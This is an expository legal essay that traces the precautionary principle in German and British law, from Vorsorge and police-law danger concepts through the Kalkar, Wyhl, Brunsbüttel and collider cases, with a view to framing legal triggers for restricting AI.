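# Precaution in German and British law, and its use as a legal trigger for restricting AI

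## What legal precaution is and how it came into German and British law

Legal precaution is the set of rules under which a state may, and sometimes must, restrict an activity before scientists have settled whether it does harm. It developed in environmental law, where regulators often suspected that a substance or process did grave damage, but the studies were incomplete or conflicting, and waiting for proof could mean waiting for the damage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it arose partly from dissatisfaction with how governments had decided such cases, because officials had often disregarded early warnings and failed to prevent avoidable damage.

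In the *Leitlinien Umweltvorsorge* (guidelines on environmental precaution), the West German federal government (Bundesregierung, 1986) expected the European inventory of existing chemicals to list about 98,000 substances. Scientists knew enough about the long-term effects of low concentrations on people for only a few substances, and they generally assumed that carcinogens had no safe threshold. The government concluded that gaps in knowledge must not lead it to give up precaution. It added that nobody should doubt that a long-term risk was real merely because no one could yet quantify it.

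New technologies raise the same problem. In the second volume of its *Late lessons* reports, the European Environment Agency considers precaution particularly relevant where little is known compared with what is unknown, and gives emerging technologies as its example. AI models fit that description because researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and there is no long record of accidents to settle the question.

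### The parts of a legal trigger

The precautionary principle is the idea that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm does not by itself justify delaying protective measures. An official who accepts this idea still does not know when or how to act. Sanden (2011), in *Ursprung, Entwicklung und Definition des Vorsorgeprinzips*, explains why by using the legal philosopher Robert Alexy's distinction between rules and principles. A rule attaches a definite consequence to defined facts. A principle requires people to realise some good as far as possible, so whoever applies it has to weigh that good against others. Precaution in its general form is a principle in this sense. Before an authority can use it to stop a factory or a product launch, a legislature has to turn it into a legal trigger, which is a condition written into law that, once met, permits or obliges the authority to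 restrict an activity.

Suppose a plant wants to discharge a new solvent into a river that supplies drinking water. A workable trigger has to settle seven things.

- The harm: which damage counts, and how severe it must be. Illness among people who drink the water surely counts; the loss of a fish species may not.
- The likelihood: how probable the harm must be, a matter that German lawyers handle with the concepts of danger and risk.
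- The evidence: whether one animal study is enough or the authority needs agreement among experts, and who has to produce the data.
- The decision-maker: a minister, a specialist agency, a parliament or a court.
- The weighing: whether the authority must set the restriction against its cost, and by what method.
- The measure: what the authority may then do. The Umweltbundesamt's *Precautionary principle*, an overview by Germany's federal environment agency, describes a range from demands for information to outright bans on an activity or a substance.
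- The expiry: when the restriction lapses, or who must review it as the science improves.

It is easy to confuse the likelihood of harm with the strength of the evidence about it. An engineer can have excellent evidence that a valve will almost never fail, while a toxicologist can have very poor evidence about a solvent that may well be poisonous. If a statute refers only to "a risk", officials and courts have to guess which of these situations the legislature meant.

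Breaking precaution into parts in this way also helps avoid national stereotypes. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, found that neither side of the Atlantic was categorically more precautionary than the other. How cautious a government was depended more on the particular risk than on its national system of regulation. A simple contrast between a precautionary Germany and a Britain that weighs costs is likely to be unreliable for the same reason.

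### Three versions of the principle

Writers on precaution disagree about what it requires. *Precautions & nature*, a critical essay, puts the number of definitions at twenty or more. It is especially critical of the strong ones and describes the weak ones as so mild that no reasonable person could object. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports the critics' usual objection that the principle is vacuous on a weak reading and irrational on a strong one. For a lawyer, the useful way to distinguish versions of the principle is by what they require an official to do, which gives three versions.

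In the no-excuse version, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted at the United Nations environment conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under it, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The declaration is not a binding treaty, and states are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities".

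The principle rules out only one argument for delay, which is that the science is unfinished. A government can still delay because it has more urgent problems or because the measure costs too much. The term "cost-effective" allows the argument about cost, and it also brings back some of the uncertainty that the principle is supposed to neutralise, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires an estimate of how much harm it prevents. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* describes a similarly modest international practice, in which states act where they have sufficient scientific evidence and can justify the measure on reasonable judgments of cost-effectiveness.

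The permissive version of precaution allows authorities to act despite uncertainty. Under the rule of law, officials need a legal basis to interfere with anyone's business, and traditional police law gave them one only when harm was sufficiently likely. A precautionary power lets them act earlier. A company can no longer defeat a restriction merely by showing that proof is missing, though it can still argue that the suspicion is groundless or the measure excessive. Residents who want the authority to act gain less, because it may decline to use its power.

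The proof-of-safety version is the strictest, requiring that an activity with uncertain risks be restricted until someone has shown that it is safe. The World Charter for Nature, a 1982 resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, comes close to this version in providing that activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Proof of safety is unworkable as a general rule. *Precautions & nature* calls such a principle paralysing because it forbids regulation, inaction and every step in between. A pesticide ban, for example, carries its own risks if farmers lose crops or switch to something worse. Sanden, who defends the precautionary principle, also accepts that a state cannot refuse a new technology merely because nobody yet knows everything about its effects.

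The objection is much weaker against a bounded trigger. Medicines regulators require evidence of safety before a drug goes on sale. This doesn't lead to paralysis because the law limits the requirement to one class of product, specifies the trials and lets the regulator accept some risk in return for a benefit. Whether a proof-of-safety rule is workable therefore depends on the other parts of the trigger, above all on what the law accepts as showing safety.

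A state can also have a duty to act without demanding proof of safety from anyone. The Umweltbundesamt writes that precaution can "legitimise or even demand" state action, and leaves the choice of means to the legislature. Much of German law goes further than permitting the state to act, but stops short of banning everything unproven.

### Vorsorge as German policy

The German word for precaution is *Vorsorge*, which in everyday use means making provision for the future. In law it means protection that starts below the threshold of danger. In *Umweltrecht im Anthropozän*, Köck, Markus and Reese (2023) trace one of its roots to the early eighteenth century, when the Saxon mining official Hans Carl von Carlowitz worried that the mines would run out of timber and, for economic rather than ecological reasons, called for forestry that would keep up the supply.

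Environmental *Vorsorge* entered federal policy in October 1971, when Chancellor Willy Brandt sent parliament the first environmental programme of a German federal government (Bundesregierung, 1971). In his introduction, the interior minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote that environmental protection must use *Vorsorge* and planning to prevent damage, not merely react to it. For the sake of future generations, the programme also called for a safety margin so that people would never fully use up nature's capacity to absorb pollution.

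Turning this into law took a constitutional amendment, because the federation had lacked the power to legislate on air pollution and noise. The Federal Immission Control Act (*Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*), the country's main statute on both, came into force on 1 April 1974. Until the late 1960s, officials had treated pollution control mainly as a matter of trade and police law. According to the Bundesregierung (1978), the Act made precaution a binding aim that went beyond protection against harmful effects. In practice, emission limits for industrial plants were based on the state of the art in abatement technology, which operators had to use. The authority did not first have to link a particular illness to a particular plant.

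Within a few years of the first statute, industry was disputing the cost of precaution and the predictability of its triggers. The oil crisis had ended years of fast growth, and companies affected by the rules said environmental policy was blocking a recovery. A court temporarily halted construction of a coal-fired power station at Voerde, and investors began to ask how much legal certainty a permit gave them. The government held to its principles but promised proposals to make the pollution limits used in permits more secure.

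The environmental report of 1976 updated the 1971 programme, and the guidelines of 1986 worked out the idea of precaution in detail. According to the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, the government declared precaution a guiding principle in both documents, alongside the polluter-pays principle and cooperation with industry and society. In 1984 parliament asked for a plan to cut harmful emissions drastically and in stages. By 1986 the forests of central Europe were visibly sick, and the federal government saw the extent of the damage as evidence that its monitoring and forecasting had been inadequate.

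The guidelines are more restrained than that origin might suggest. The government considered a return to pre-industrial conditions neither possible nor desirable, and it accepted that some risk would always remain. Precautionary measures had to be suitable and necessary, and the effort had to be in proportion to the risk. Authorities were to revisit emission limits at intervals as science and technology advanced. The guidelines also distinguished *Vorsorge* as a political principle, which guides the government, from *Vorsorge* as a legal principle, which needs a statute and a specific form in each field, so a minister cannot close a plant by citing the guidelines. This distinction still matters for anyone who wants to use precaution against a new technology.

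Precaution later gained a stronger basis in German law. The Umweltbundesamt cites the 1990 treaty on German unification, which committed the legislature to the principle, and Article 20a of the constitution, which requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life with responsibility for future generations. The idea also spread abroad in a narrower form. German lawyers distinguish the care of resources, which keeps reserves of clean air, water and land for later use, from precaution against uncertain harm, and Köck and colleagues observe that the European and international debate is overwhelmingly about the second.

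### The British White Paper and the EU treaty

Britain adopted precaution later and tied it to cost from the beginning. In September 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government published *This Common Inheritance*, a White Paper (a formal statement of government policy) on the environment. It said that where there were significant risks of environmental damage, the government would be prepared to limit dangerous materials or pollutants even without conclusive scientific knowledge, if the balance of likely costs and benefits justified it.

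That proviso is stricter than the "cost-effective" condition in the Rio text two years later. A measure can be the cheapest way of reaching a goal and still cost more than the goal is worth, in which case it would be cost-effective but fail the British test. A White Paper does not change the law; this one set out for officials and the public how ministers meant to use powers they already had.

Germany and Britain came to share a legal commitment to precaution through European law. The Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, made precaution a basis of the European Union's environmental policy, and the provision is now in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EU judges also applied precaution to human health. In the 1998 case on BSE, or mad cow disease, which Sanden lists among the leading rulings, the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on British beef exports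 although scientists had not settled how great the risk to people was. In 2000 the European Commission tried to make authorities apply the principle more rigorously. According to Sanden's summary, it wanted them to identify the possible effects, evaluate the available data and establish the extent of the uncertainty before invoking precaution, and then to keep measures proportionate and open to review.

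The treaty still binds Germany. It stopped binding Britain when the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, and British ministers now have a domestic duty under the Environment Act 2021.

### A constitutional court and a sovereign parliament

The two countries also differ in how citizens and companies can challenge a decision on precaution. Germany has a written constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, which ranks above ordinary statutes. Its fundamental rights bind parliament as well as the government, and the Federal Constitutional Court can strike down a statute that violates them. People who believe the state has infringed their rights can complain to that court, usually after trying the ordinary courts.

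These rights can support arguments both for and against restrictions. A company facing a ban can invoke its right to property and its freedom to carry on a trade. A resident who fears for her life or health can argue that the state has failed in its duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*), the constitutional duty to shield people from harm that others cause.

Britain has no single constitutional document that ranks above ordinary law. Parliament is sovereign, which means that it can make or repeal any law and no court can set aside an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, the higher courts can declare an Act incompatible with human rights, but the Act stays in force unless Parliament changes it or ministers do so under powers Parliament has given them. Courts can, however, control the conduct of ministers and agencies. In judicial review, a judge asks whether the minister stayed within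 the powers Parliament granted, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion open to a rational person. These are tests of whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. A minister who loses can often retake the decision lawfully and reach the same result.

If the German and British parliaments passed identical Acts letting an agency halt an activity on reasonable suspicion of grave harm, the Acts would be open to different challenges. In Germany, a company subject to the Act could challenge it as disproportionate, and a resident could challenge it as too weak to protect her. In Britain, neither could ask a court to strike the Act down, and most of the litigation would be about what "reasonable suspicion" means and whether the agency had it. If the parliaments passed nothing, a German resident could still ask the Constitutional Court to enforce the state's duty to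 protect her. A British resident could rely on the narrower protective duties that courts derive from the European Convention on Human Rights, but no judge could order Parliament to legislate.

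## How German law sorts danger, risk and residual risk

German administrative law sorts possible harm into danger, suspected danger, risk and residual risk, and the category determines what officials may do. They can intervene against a danger under general police powers, but a suspected danger usually entitles them only to investigate. To act against a risk, they need a statute that provides for precaution. Everyone must tolerate residual risk. Danger is the oldest category, and the others developed around it.

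### Danger and the Kreuzberg judgment

To foster patriotic feeling, the Berlin police banned any building tall enough to spoil the view of a monument in the Kreuzberg district to the wars of liberation against Napoleon. A landowner sued after they refused to let him build a four-storey house, and on 14 June 1882 the Prussian Higher Administrative Court decided in his favour. The police had relied on a general clause in the Prussian legal code of 1794 that empowered them to counteract dangers, and the court held that preserving a pleasant view had nothing to do with danger. Huber, in *Risk Decisions in German Constitutional and Administrative Law*, considers the ruling the birth of modern public law in Germany.

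After Kreuzberg, the police could no longer use the general clause for whatever they thought desirable. It covered danger and nothing else.

A danger, in this sense, is a situation sufficiently likely to lead to harm if events run their course. An official who wants to intervene must therefore forecast whether harm is likely. The harm need not be certain or imminent, but a neutral observer with ordinary experience would have to regard it as likely on the facts available at the time. If the forecast meets that test, the official may order what is necessary and proportionate to avert the harm, such as clearing a building or stopping a machine. Otherwise the general clause authorises no order.

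### The sliding scale

German courts decide whether harm is "sufficiently likely" by using the *je-desto* formula ("the more, the less"), under which the more valuable the threatened good and the greater the possible harm, the less probable the harm has to be. In a lecture printed in Benda, Joschek and colleagues' *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981), Ernst Benda, then president of the Federal Constitutional Court, explained that the formula came from police law and applies with particular force to technical risks. In one of Huber's examples, life ranks above freedom of movement, so officials may act on a weaker forecast when lives are at stake.

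The idea can be written as an inequality:

p ≥ T/H

Here p is the probability of the harm, H is its size, and T is the expected harm at which the state may step in. Suppose T is 0.01 deaths. If a loose cornice above a footpath could kill one person, officials may act when the chance of that is at least 1 in 100. The threshold falls to 1 in 100,000 for a chlorine tank that could kill 1,000 people, and to 1 in 10 million for an accident that could kill 100,000.

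These numbers are illustrative. German courts have not fixed a value for T, and they do not measure H in a single unit. Judges rank the goods at stake and describe likelihood in words. They hold that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability required, but they have not adopted the formula's strict proportion, under which a harm a thousand times as great requires only a thousandth of the probability.

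However, the threshold approaches zero as H grows. If the harm is the death of all eight billion people alive, a T of 0.01 gives a threshold of about 1 in 800 billion, which is so low that nobody can tell a real possibility from a mistake in the calculation. The law needs a lower boundary, or the mere mention of a catastrophe would justify any restriction. The Constitutional Court confirmed part of that boundary in 2002, in a decision about mobile phone masts. As Sanden (2006) reports in *Das Vorsorgeprinzip im europäischen und deutschen Umweltrecht*, the court held that the state has no duty to take precautions against purely hypothetical hazards. A later complaint about a particle collider tested the same boundary with the largest possible H.

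The sliding scale also makes it harder to separate danger from risk. Marburger (1981) pointed out that even a remote possibility can exceptionally count as a danger if the harm is grave enough, and that both concepts consist of the same two elements, probability and extent of harm. Benda thought the difference was partly one of degree and partly a matter of where the probability comes from. Everyday experience is enough to judge a loose cornice, but engineers assessing a reactor core have to extrapolate from models and component tests because there are too few accidents to learn from. Sanden prefers to describe a slope running from damage through danger and risk to residual risk. That is a fair description of the facts, but an official who has only the general police clause still needs to know where on the slope a case falls.

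### Suspected danger

German lawyers speak of a suspected danger (*Gefahrenverdacht*) when officials have indications that harm may be coming but lack the facts to forecast it. According to Huber, the courts and most scholars treat this as a danger of lower probability, because the authorities would otherwise have to wait until something went wrong. Other scholars think the authorities have no power to interfere with anyone's rights unless a danger is proven.

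That reading could easily have undone the Kreuzberg limit, so the courts narrowed what it permits. Officials may investigate the facts but may not yet act against the possible danger itself.

An investigation can still be drastic. In one case that Huber describes, the authorities suspected that a herd of calves had received hormones in their feed, and the animals were slaughtered. The feed turned out to be lawful, but the Federal Court of Justice still considered the slaughter lawful because there had been no other way to settle the question. To the farmer, this might have seemed no different from a ban. Legally, though, a power to investigate lasts only while there are facts to establish.

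### Risk and the two statutes

A power to investigate is of little use if no investigation can produce the answer in a reasonable time. Huber classifies such cases as risk. In his account, a risk exists when harm is not probable enough to count as danger, or when scientists cannot determine whether it is and will not be able to soon. His examples include drugs, food preservatives and exposure to certain kinds of radiation.

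Police law was also poorly suited to harm that builds up from many small contributions. If a hundred factories upwind of a forest each emit too little sulphur to damage a single tree, none of them counts as a danger, but their combined emissions can still kill the trees. Sanden gives such cumulative damage as a reason why the concept of suspected danger was not enough, and adds that authorities cannot wait until harm is sufficiently likely before protecting groundwater used for drinking. An authority that acted earlier under the general clause would have repeated the mistake of the Berlin police, so Parliament had to create the power to do so.

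It did so for industrial plants in section 5(1) of the Federal Immission Control Act of 1974. No. 1 requires the operator of a plant that needs a licence to build and run it so that it cannot cause harmful environmental effects, other dangers, or substantial disadvantages and nuisances. No. 2 also requires the operator to take precautions against such effects, in particular through measures that match the state of the art. Guidance from the Regierungspräsidium Gießen, a regional authority in Hesse, lists protection and precaution as separate duties (*Überwachung nach § 52 BImSchG*, 2022).

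The two numbers cover almost the same harms but differ in how much the authority has to know. No. 1 applies only if harm is sufficiently likely and the authority can trace it to the plant, whereas no. 2 requires only a reasonable concern. In a case about a district heating plant in Heidelberg, the Federal Administrative Court read no. 2 as covering pollutants that travel long distances. According to Sanden, this means looking at total emissions, even if no single source can be shown to do damage. An operator who does not meet the duty in no. 2 cannot get a licence, but neighbours can generally go to court only over no. 1, because German judges regard precaution under this Act as a benefit to the public at large.

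The Atomic Energy Act of 1959, by contrast, combines protection and precaution in one requirement. Section 7(2) no. 3 allows a licence only if the applicant has taken the necessary precautions against damage, based on the latest knowledge in science and technology, according to *German Atomic Energy Act (Atomgesetz)* on the federal and state governments' information portal. "Precaution against damage" (*Schadensvorsorge*) includes both defence against danger and precaution against risk. Parliament has since ruled out licences for new nuclear power stations, so the provision now matters only for modifying and dismantling old ones. Yet most of what German courts have said about residual risk comes from disputes about this provision.

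### The Kalkar decision

On 18 December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a prototype fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. Fast breeders are designed to produce more fissile material, in the form of plutonium, than they use. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked and lost in the first court.

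The state's higher administrative court took his appeal more seriously. It thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such reactors, given what a plutonium industry could mean for public safety and civil liberties. It could not set aside a federal statute of this kind itself, so it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court (*Bundesverfassungsgericht*). According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the referring court reasoned that section 7 violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law in so far as it allowed fast breeders.

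The Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) upheld the provision in *Kalkar Case 1* on 8 August 1978. It agreed that only parliament could decide whether the country should use nuclear energy, because the decision deeply affected citizens' freedom and living conditions. But parliament had made that decision in the Atomic Energy Act, which covered fast breeder reactors. Parliament did not also have to declare that it accepted the risks.

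#### Why the court accepted an open standard

The court next considered whether "necessary precaution" was too vague. It compared three standards that a statute can use to tie safety requirements to technical progress. Benda's lecture names a statute for each.

| Standard | Example | What officials have to establish | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | Machine safety law of the time | What most practitioners accept | Lags behind new developments |
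| State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | Federal Immission Control Act | What the most advanced engineering can do, whether or not most practitioners accept it | Harder to establish when experts disagree |
| State of science and technology (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*) | Atomic Energy Act | What the latest scientific findings show to be necessary | No obvious ceiling on what officials can demand |

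A shut-off valve illustrates how the three standards differ. Under the recognised rules, an operator can install the model that most engineers use. If a better one has proved itself in a pilot plant, the state of the art may require it. If research shows that a safe valve would have to withstand temperatures that no existing valve survives, the state of science and technology requires the authority to refuse the licence. The Atomic Energy Act does not limit the required precaution to what engineers can currently build. The standards also differ on cost. A legal opinion for BAFU, the Swiss environment office, describes the state of the art as technology that businesses can use on economically acceptable terms, while the state of science and technology extends to techniques not yet tried in operation.

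The Constitutional Court thought that fixed rules would be a regression "at the expense of safety". If parliament had prescribed the thickness of a reactor vessel in 1959, the rule would have protected people only against the accidents that engineers understood then, and an operator who complied could have refused to do more. Under an open term, the required level of precaution rises as knowledge grows, and parliament does not have to amend the law. The court called this the dynamic protection of fundamental rights.

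Because the legislature left the requirements open, operators cannot tell from the statute what they must do, and agencies and judges have to fill in the gaps. The court accepted this legal uncertainty because the alternatives were impractical rules or no rules.

In practice, committees of engineers supply much of the missing content, which raises a constitutional problem. Benda reported the prevailing view that a statute may refer to a particular published edition of a private body's technical rules, but may not adopt the body's future rules in advance, because parliament would then be handing over its power to make law. He saw clear advantages in Marburger's solution, a statutory presumption that an expert committee's rules reflect the state of the art unless someone shows otherwise.

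#### Residual risk and the duty to look again

The farmer could still object that nobody had ruled out an accident. The court replied that the Act does not tolerate damage from a reactor but permits a licence even though nobody can exclude future damage with absolute certainty. It reasoned that insisting on certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost every technology that needs state approval.

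The court set the boundary using the standard of practical reason, which it borrowed from the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer. As Benda summarises it, the authority may grant a licence only if damage is practically excluded, judged by the state of science and technology. Any uncertainty beyond that point is residual risk, which all citizens have to bear. The court tied this to the sliding scale, under which the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident that the authority may accept. It left the assessment to the executive, which can adjust safety measures faster than parliament.

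The court said that the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine a law if unforeseen developments call its basis into question. That duty had not yet arisen, because Kalkar was only a prototype and parliament would not decide on the industrial use of breeders until the 1990s at the earliest. But all state bodies had to make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time. If the responsible political bodies came to see some probability that the feared dangers would occur, parliament would have to act again. Until then, the choice belonged to parliament and the government, because judges had no legal criteria for making it.

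This is a weaker safeguard than an expiry date, because parliament had no deadline and the court did not say how much new evidence would be enough. The Deutscher Bundestag (1978) did look again, debating the reactor and a proposed commission of inquiry four months after the ruling. A later commission examined whether the reactor should start up, and its majority and minority published separate recommendations in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982). Builders finished the plant in 1985 after repeated political interference, according to Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*. By then the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, and the reactor never went into operation.

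### Wyhl and harm that nobody can confirm or rule out

Kalkar left open how much had to be known about a possible harm before precaution covered it. The Federal Administrative Court answered that question in a dispute over a nuclear power station planned at Wyhl on the upper Rhine, where opponents had occupied the building site for nine months in 1975 (Winter 2012, *Aufstieg und Fall der Kernenergie in Deutschland*). On 19 December 1985 the court upheld the first partial licence.

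The residents lost, but the court defined precaution broadly. The authority must consider harm that present knowledge can neither establish nor exclude. In such cases there is not yet a danger in the sense of police law, only a suspected danger or what the court called a "potential for concern" (*Besorgnispotential*).

The same state of knowledge can therefore have different consequences depending on the statute. An unconfirmed suspicion allows officials to investigate under the general police clause, but under the Atomic Energy Act it can be a reason to demand a thicker wall or refuse the licence, because parliament has made precaution a condition of operating.

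The court combined this broad definition with a narrow role for judges. The licensing authority alone is responsible for investigating and assessing risks, including deciding which are acceptable. A court checks whether the authority had sufficient data and took account of the state of science and technology at the time of its decision, but does not replace the authority's assessment with its own. The law therefore entitled the residents to protection against poorly understood harm, but they could not ask a judge to decide how serious it was. *Gestuftes Genehmigungsverfahren, Schadensvorsorge, verwaltungsgerichtliche Kontrolldichte* (1986), an early article on the judgment, already described these ideas as having considerable influence outside nuclear law.

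### Brunsbüttel and the deliberate attack

Most technical safety law deals with accidents, but in 2008 the Federal Administrative Court had to decide how far precaution extends to deliberate harm. In November 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection had licensed a store beside the Brunsbüttel nuclear power station to hold up to 80 casks of spent fuel for 40 years. A man who lived about six kilometres away feared that terrorists might crash an airliner into the building or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks.

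The higher administrative court in Schleswig dismissed his claim. It reasoned that terrorists target the state and the public in general, so the operator's duty to guard against them served only the general interest and gave no individual a right to sue.

The Federal Administrative Court rejected that argument on 10 April 2008 (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008). It held that people who live within reach of the radiation form an identifiable group whatever the attacker's motives, and that a person's own risk does not disappear because many others share it. The court also refused to treat every event beyond the accidents that a plant is designed to withstand as residual risk, as one reading of a 1997 judgment suggested. Since precaution after Wyhl covered mere potentials for concern, the court held that it would be absurd to require precautions against those while leaving a clearly recognised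 accident scenario to the authority's discretion.

One definition of residual risk is the risk that nobody can reduce further. If the state of science and technology requires a safety measure, the harm it guards against cannot be residual. The boundary of residual risk can therefore shift. Licensing authorities had once considered aircraft crashes too improbable to require precautions, but by 2008 the prevailing safety concept for nuclear plants included measures against them. The federal interior ministry considered a deliberate crash unlikely but would not classify it as residual risk.

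To claim protection, a resident has to describe a course of events that reveals a gap in the existing protection, is too probable to count as residual risk, and could expose him to more harm than the law allows. If he succeeds, he can insist on the required level of protection, but the authority decides how to provide it, so he cannot demand a particular wall or guard.

The court sent the case back to Schleswig, where the judges had to decide only whether the authority had based its conclusions on sufficient data and had not reached them arbitrarily. Even under this limited review, the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013) revoked the licence in June 2013, when the building was already in use, because the authority had not adequately investigated and assessed the risks.

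### Whether residual risk is a political choice

In February 1987 the Social Democrats in the Bundestag introduced a bill to end the use of nuclear power. They argued in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Beendigung der energiewirtschaftlichen Nutzung der Kernenergie* (1987) that the accidents at Harrisburg and Chernobyl had made real the "residual risks" previously considered hypothetical. Their argument reflects a more general objection that the term "residual risk" makes a decision about how much danger other people must live with sound like a measurement.

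Good evidence supports the objection. Benda, then president of the court that had adopted the standard of practical reason, conceded that the standard gives no reliable boundary because applying it involves a value judgment. He also found it unclear whether cost may count. Breuer and Marburger had proposed that the state should avert danger whatever the expense, but require precautions against risk only where they were technically feasible and economically reasonable. Benda thought this defensible, provided that cost did not decide whether scientists considered a precaution necessary. If he was right, the size of the residual risk depends partly on what society is willing to pay.

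The governments that applied the Act also disagreed about the boundary between necessary precaution and residual risk. The Brunsbüttel judgment records a dispute from 2003 over measures against very rare events such as aircraft crashes. The federal environment ministry classed these measures in principle as necessary precaution, while some state governments thought they merely reduced residual risk and were therefore discretionary.

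The objection is right about T in the formula p ≥ T/H, because no experiment can show how much expected harm a society should accept before it intervenes. It is much less convincing about p. Engineers can assess whether a cask would survive the impact of an airliner, even if their answer is uncertain, and an authority that gets this wrong or never asks can lose in court. The Schleswig judges found that the authority had done its work badly without having to decide how much risk was acceptable.

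The harder problem is who sets T. Kalkar allows parliament to take the basic decision and leave the acceptable level of risk to the executive, and Wyhl keeps the courts from second-guessing the result. An agency can therefore make a major political choice in what is labelled a technical assessment. As a remedy, Benda proposed that if parliament could not write the safety standards itself, it should at least regulate who sits on the expert committees and how they work, with minority opinions represented. Until it did so, he thought the courts should not treat the committees' rules as binding.

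Parliament can also stop accepting a risk that the law had allowed licensing authorities to accept. When it decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, it did not first have to show that the reactors had become more likely to fail, even though the authorities had been entitled to accept the same risk for decades.

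## When the German constitution obliges the state to act against catastrophe

The German parliament can stop accepting a risk whenever a majority wants to. A citizen's power to force the state to act against the majority's wishes depends mainly on Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, which gives everyone the right to life and physical integrity. On its face, this right protects people from being killed or injured by the state. The text does not mention dangers from other sources, such as factories, terrorists or foreign air forces.

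Since its abortion ruling of 1975, the Federal Constitutional Court has held that the state must also protect people when someone else threatens their lives. As Frau and Brunner (2026) explain in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, the court bases this duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*) on its view that fundamental rights form an objective order of values, which the state has to realise in every area of life. The duty applies even if parliament has passed no statute on the hazard.

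### Why the duty is hard to enforce

When the state itself violates a right, the remedy is usually obvious because a court can order it to stop, but a failure to protect has no single remedy. If a chemical plant endangers a village, the state could close the plant, cap its emissions, inspect it more often or move the villagers, and the Basic Law does not specify which. The Federal Constitutional Court leaves that choice to parliament and the government. It finds a breach only if they have taken no protective measures at all, or if their measures are wholly unsuitable, completely inadequate or well short of the aim.

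Governments can meet this standard easily. A limit on the plant's emissions would probably be enough even if half the country's toxicologists considered it too lax, but probably not if nobody measured or enforced it.

A man who lived 20 metres from a mobile phone mast tested the standard in 2002. According to the radiation newsletter Strahlentelex, he complained of an irregular heartbeat and hearing damage when he spent long periods at home. The courts in Rhineland-Palatinate dismissed his claim because the mast met every legal limit and nothing proved that it had caused his symptoms. He then argued before the Constitutional Court that the limits themselves were too weak to satisfy the duty to protect.

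On 28 February 2002 a chamber of the court rejected his complaint, holding that the state did not have to tighten the limits without reliable scientific findings that they were inadequate. The chamber also reasoned that responsibility for judging disputed science should depend on how well each branch of government can investigate it. A ministry can commission research and follow it for years, whereas a judge sees one dispute and the evidence the parties bring.

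### The complaint against the collider

The mast could at worst have harmed the people near it. Eight years later, a German citizen asked the court to prevent the end of the world, which she feared the Large Hadron Collider would cause. She lived in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research, whose collider drives two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva and makes them collide. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) recounts in its decision of 18 February that CERN had tested the collider at about 2 tera-electronvolts and planned to raise the energy to 14.

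Under one theory of gravity, collisions at energies that no laboratory had yet reached might create miniature black holes. The complainant thought such a hole could keep growing by drawing in the matter around it, and in the worst case destroy the planet in less than five years. A few scientists had issued similar warnings, including Otto Rössler of the institute for physical and theoretical chemistry in Tübingen. In *Summary of My Scientific Results on the LHC-Induced Danger to the Planet*, Rössler (2011) states that he submitted his results to the administrative court in Cologne, the Constitutional Court and the United Nations Security Council.

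She could not sue CERN, which enjoys immunity from national courts, so she asked the courts to make the German government use its powers under international law to have the energy capped at a level that older accelerators had already used. The cap was to last at least until someone had empirically refuted the warning. Germany had some influence at CERN. Each member state has one vote in the council, which normally decides by simple majority, and Germany paid about 20 per cent of the budget, according to *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert 2008), a paper by the Bundestag's research service.

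#### The physicists' case for safety

Most physicists saw no danger, and they had several arguments to fall back on if one failed. The collider might not produce any black holes. If it did, they would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which small black holes are thought to lose mass. If that theory was wrong and the holes were stable, there was still evidence of safety, because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm. Finally, white dwarfs and neutron stars could not exist if miniature black holes were able to destroy celestial bodies.

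Lübbert reports that critics objected to the argument about cosmic rays. They said that the products of a natural collision fly on at great speed and may leave the Earth before they can do damage, while those of a head-on collision in the machine could stay where they are. The argument from the stars overcomes this objection, because a white dwarf is dense enough to stop fast particles that would pass straight through the Earth.

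CERN commissioned two safety reviews. Five of the six physicists who wrote the first, in 2003, worked at institutions outside CERN. For the second, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) examined black holes and three other exotic possibilities and found no risk from them. All five authors gave a CERN address, although one had his permanent post in Moscow. Outside experts checked the draft. Some critics considered the reviewers biased and wanted a neutral body to carry out a new review. Lübbert found this understandable but thought it only partly achievable because the field was so specialised. The Swiss and French environmental assessments were no substitute, because they covered only conventional effects such as noise, waste water and lorry traffic.

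The administrative court in Cologne refused an interim order in September 2008, and the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia rejected the applicant's appeals. Both courts considered harm insufficiently likely. They found that the government had properly investigated and assessed the risk, and saw no sign that it had left out a relevant scenario.

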